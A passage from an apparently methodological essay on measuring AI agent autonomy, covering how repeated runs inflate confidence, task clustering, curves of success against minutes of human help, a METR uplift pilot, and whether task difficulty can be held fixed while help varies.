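A rater can use the logs to check whether the brief changed how independently the agent worked. If the brief prescribes steps, the rater can count how often the agent departed from them and how many consequential choices it made. If the brief requires approvals, the rater can count how often the person changed or refused anything. If these counts are the same in both conditions, equal success rates aren't evidence that giving the agent more freedom is harmless. The main analysis should still group runs by the brief they received, not by how independently the agent worked. An agent may ask more questions on harder tasks, so grouping runs by behaviour would confound autonomy with difficulty again.

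Repeated runs average out some of the luck in a single attempt, but they don't count as independent evidence. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about 0.67. For estimating the average success rate, six runs of one task are then worth

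6 / (1 + 5 × 0.67) ≈ 1.4 independent runs

So 600 runs of 100 tasks carry about as much information as 140 independent runs, and a confidence interval calculated as if all 600 were independent will be about half as wide as it should be.

In a paired study, the experimenter can cluster the results by task, calculating the difference between conditions for each task and then measuring how much those differences vary across tasks. Suppose that, over 50 tasks, open steps lower the success rate by an average of 7 percentage points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25 / √50, or about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −14 to just below zero. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate would take about 600 tasks. Tasks that share the same files or the same trick should count as one cluster. METR's 228 tasks, for example,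 belong to only 79 families.

As with *LHAW*, the choice of tasks limits how large an effect the experiment can show, so it makes sense to start with tasks of moderate difficulty.

Experiments should include several models, because the effect of autonomy may depend on a model's ability. In the data from Mehtiyev and Assunção, the choice of harness made a difference of 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 in the next generation. A study that tested only the oldest model would have missed this decline. The harnesses also differ in their tools, however, so the differences can't be attributed to autonomy alone.

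### Success as a function of human help

An assisted evaluation reduces its results to one level, the least help with which the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The experimenter could instead report the whole curve of success against human input. Suppose two agents do the same tasks with a limited number of human minutes per task, including the time to write the brief beyond a standard minimum:

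| Human minutes per task | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 65% | 70% | 72% |
| Agent B | 40% | 68% | 84% | 90% |

If the required success rate is 60%, agent A needs no help and agent B needs a few minutes, so A looks more autonomous. If the requirement is 80%, B reaches it with about 12 minutes of help and A never does. A single level would give a buyer only one of these answers. The curve also shows that B gets most of the benefit from the first five minutes of help, which is useful to a firm with little staff time.

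METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to such a curve. The pilot randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

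This result compares the human time needed for the same performance, so it doesn't require choosing a success threshold. Participants were also randomly assigned to models, so the stronger model didn't get the more skilled participants, except by chance. But they weren't randomly assigned different amounts of time. Someone with eight hours may spend the first two preparing tests that help later, and would work differently with only two. Performance two hours into a long run may therefore understate what a person could achieve with two hours in total.

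To measure the effect of help, an experimenter would randomly assign each run a limit of 0, 5, 15 or 30 minutes of help before it starts. If helpers chose how long to spend, they would probably spend the most time on runs that were going badly, which would distort the curve of performance against minutes of help.

A curve, like a level, applies only to a particular set of tasks. Drawing separate curves for easier and harder tasks keeps difficulty separate from autonomy, much as ALFUS did by giving human independence its own axis.

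### Whether difficulty exists apart from help

All these designs assume that a task's difficulty stays the same when the amount of help changes. A critic could object that difficulty depends on the conditions under which the task is done, including the available help. For example, a form in Finnish is hard for an English speaker working alone but easy with a translator in the room. On this view, the idea of reducing help while holding difficulty constant is contradictory.

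Evidence that difficulty depends on the solver gives the objection some support. *Beyond Resolution Rates* reports 12 tasks that none of its 19 agents solved, although each correct solution changed at most ten lines in one file. Human annotators had estimated that each task would take less than an hour, and four of them less than 15 minutes. The agents generally found the right file but repaired the symptom instead of the cause. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that testing different agents could change which tasks count as never solved. If difficulty varies this much with the solver, it may seem arbitrary to treat the help a solver receives as separate from difficulty.

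The best reply is that the experiment only needs difficulty to be measured under one stated condition, even if difficulty depends on help. Doctors who test a drug record how ill the patients are before treatment, and the trial still makes sense although the drug changes how ill they are afterwards. In the equation above, d is the difficulty with prescribed steps, and c and k describe what happens when the agent chooses the steps itself. The goal, the starting files, the available facts and the results that the grader accepts all stay fixed.

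The reply holds only if the study specifies its reference condition, because that choice can change which tasks count as hard. Suppose one task is blocked by a login that only the user has, and another requires a long calculation. If the agent works alone, the blocked task is impossible and the calculation is hard. If the agent may ask the user one question, the blocked task becomes the easier of the two. A finding that freedom hurts performance more on hard tasks could therefore hold under one reference condition but not another.

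The reply is weaker when the helper does part of the work. If a person writes the spreadsheet formula, the agent is no longer doing the same task it did alone. An experimenter can still measure a success rate, but it describes the agent and the helper together.
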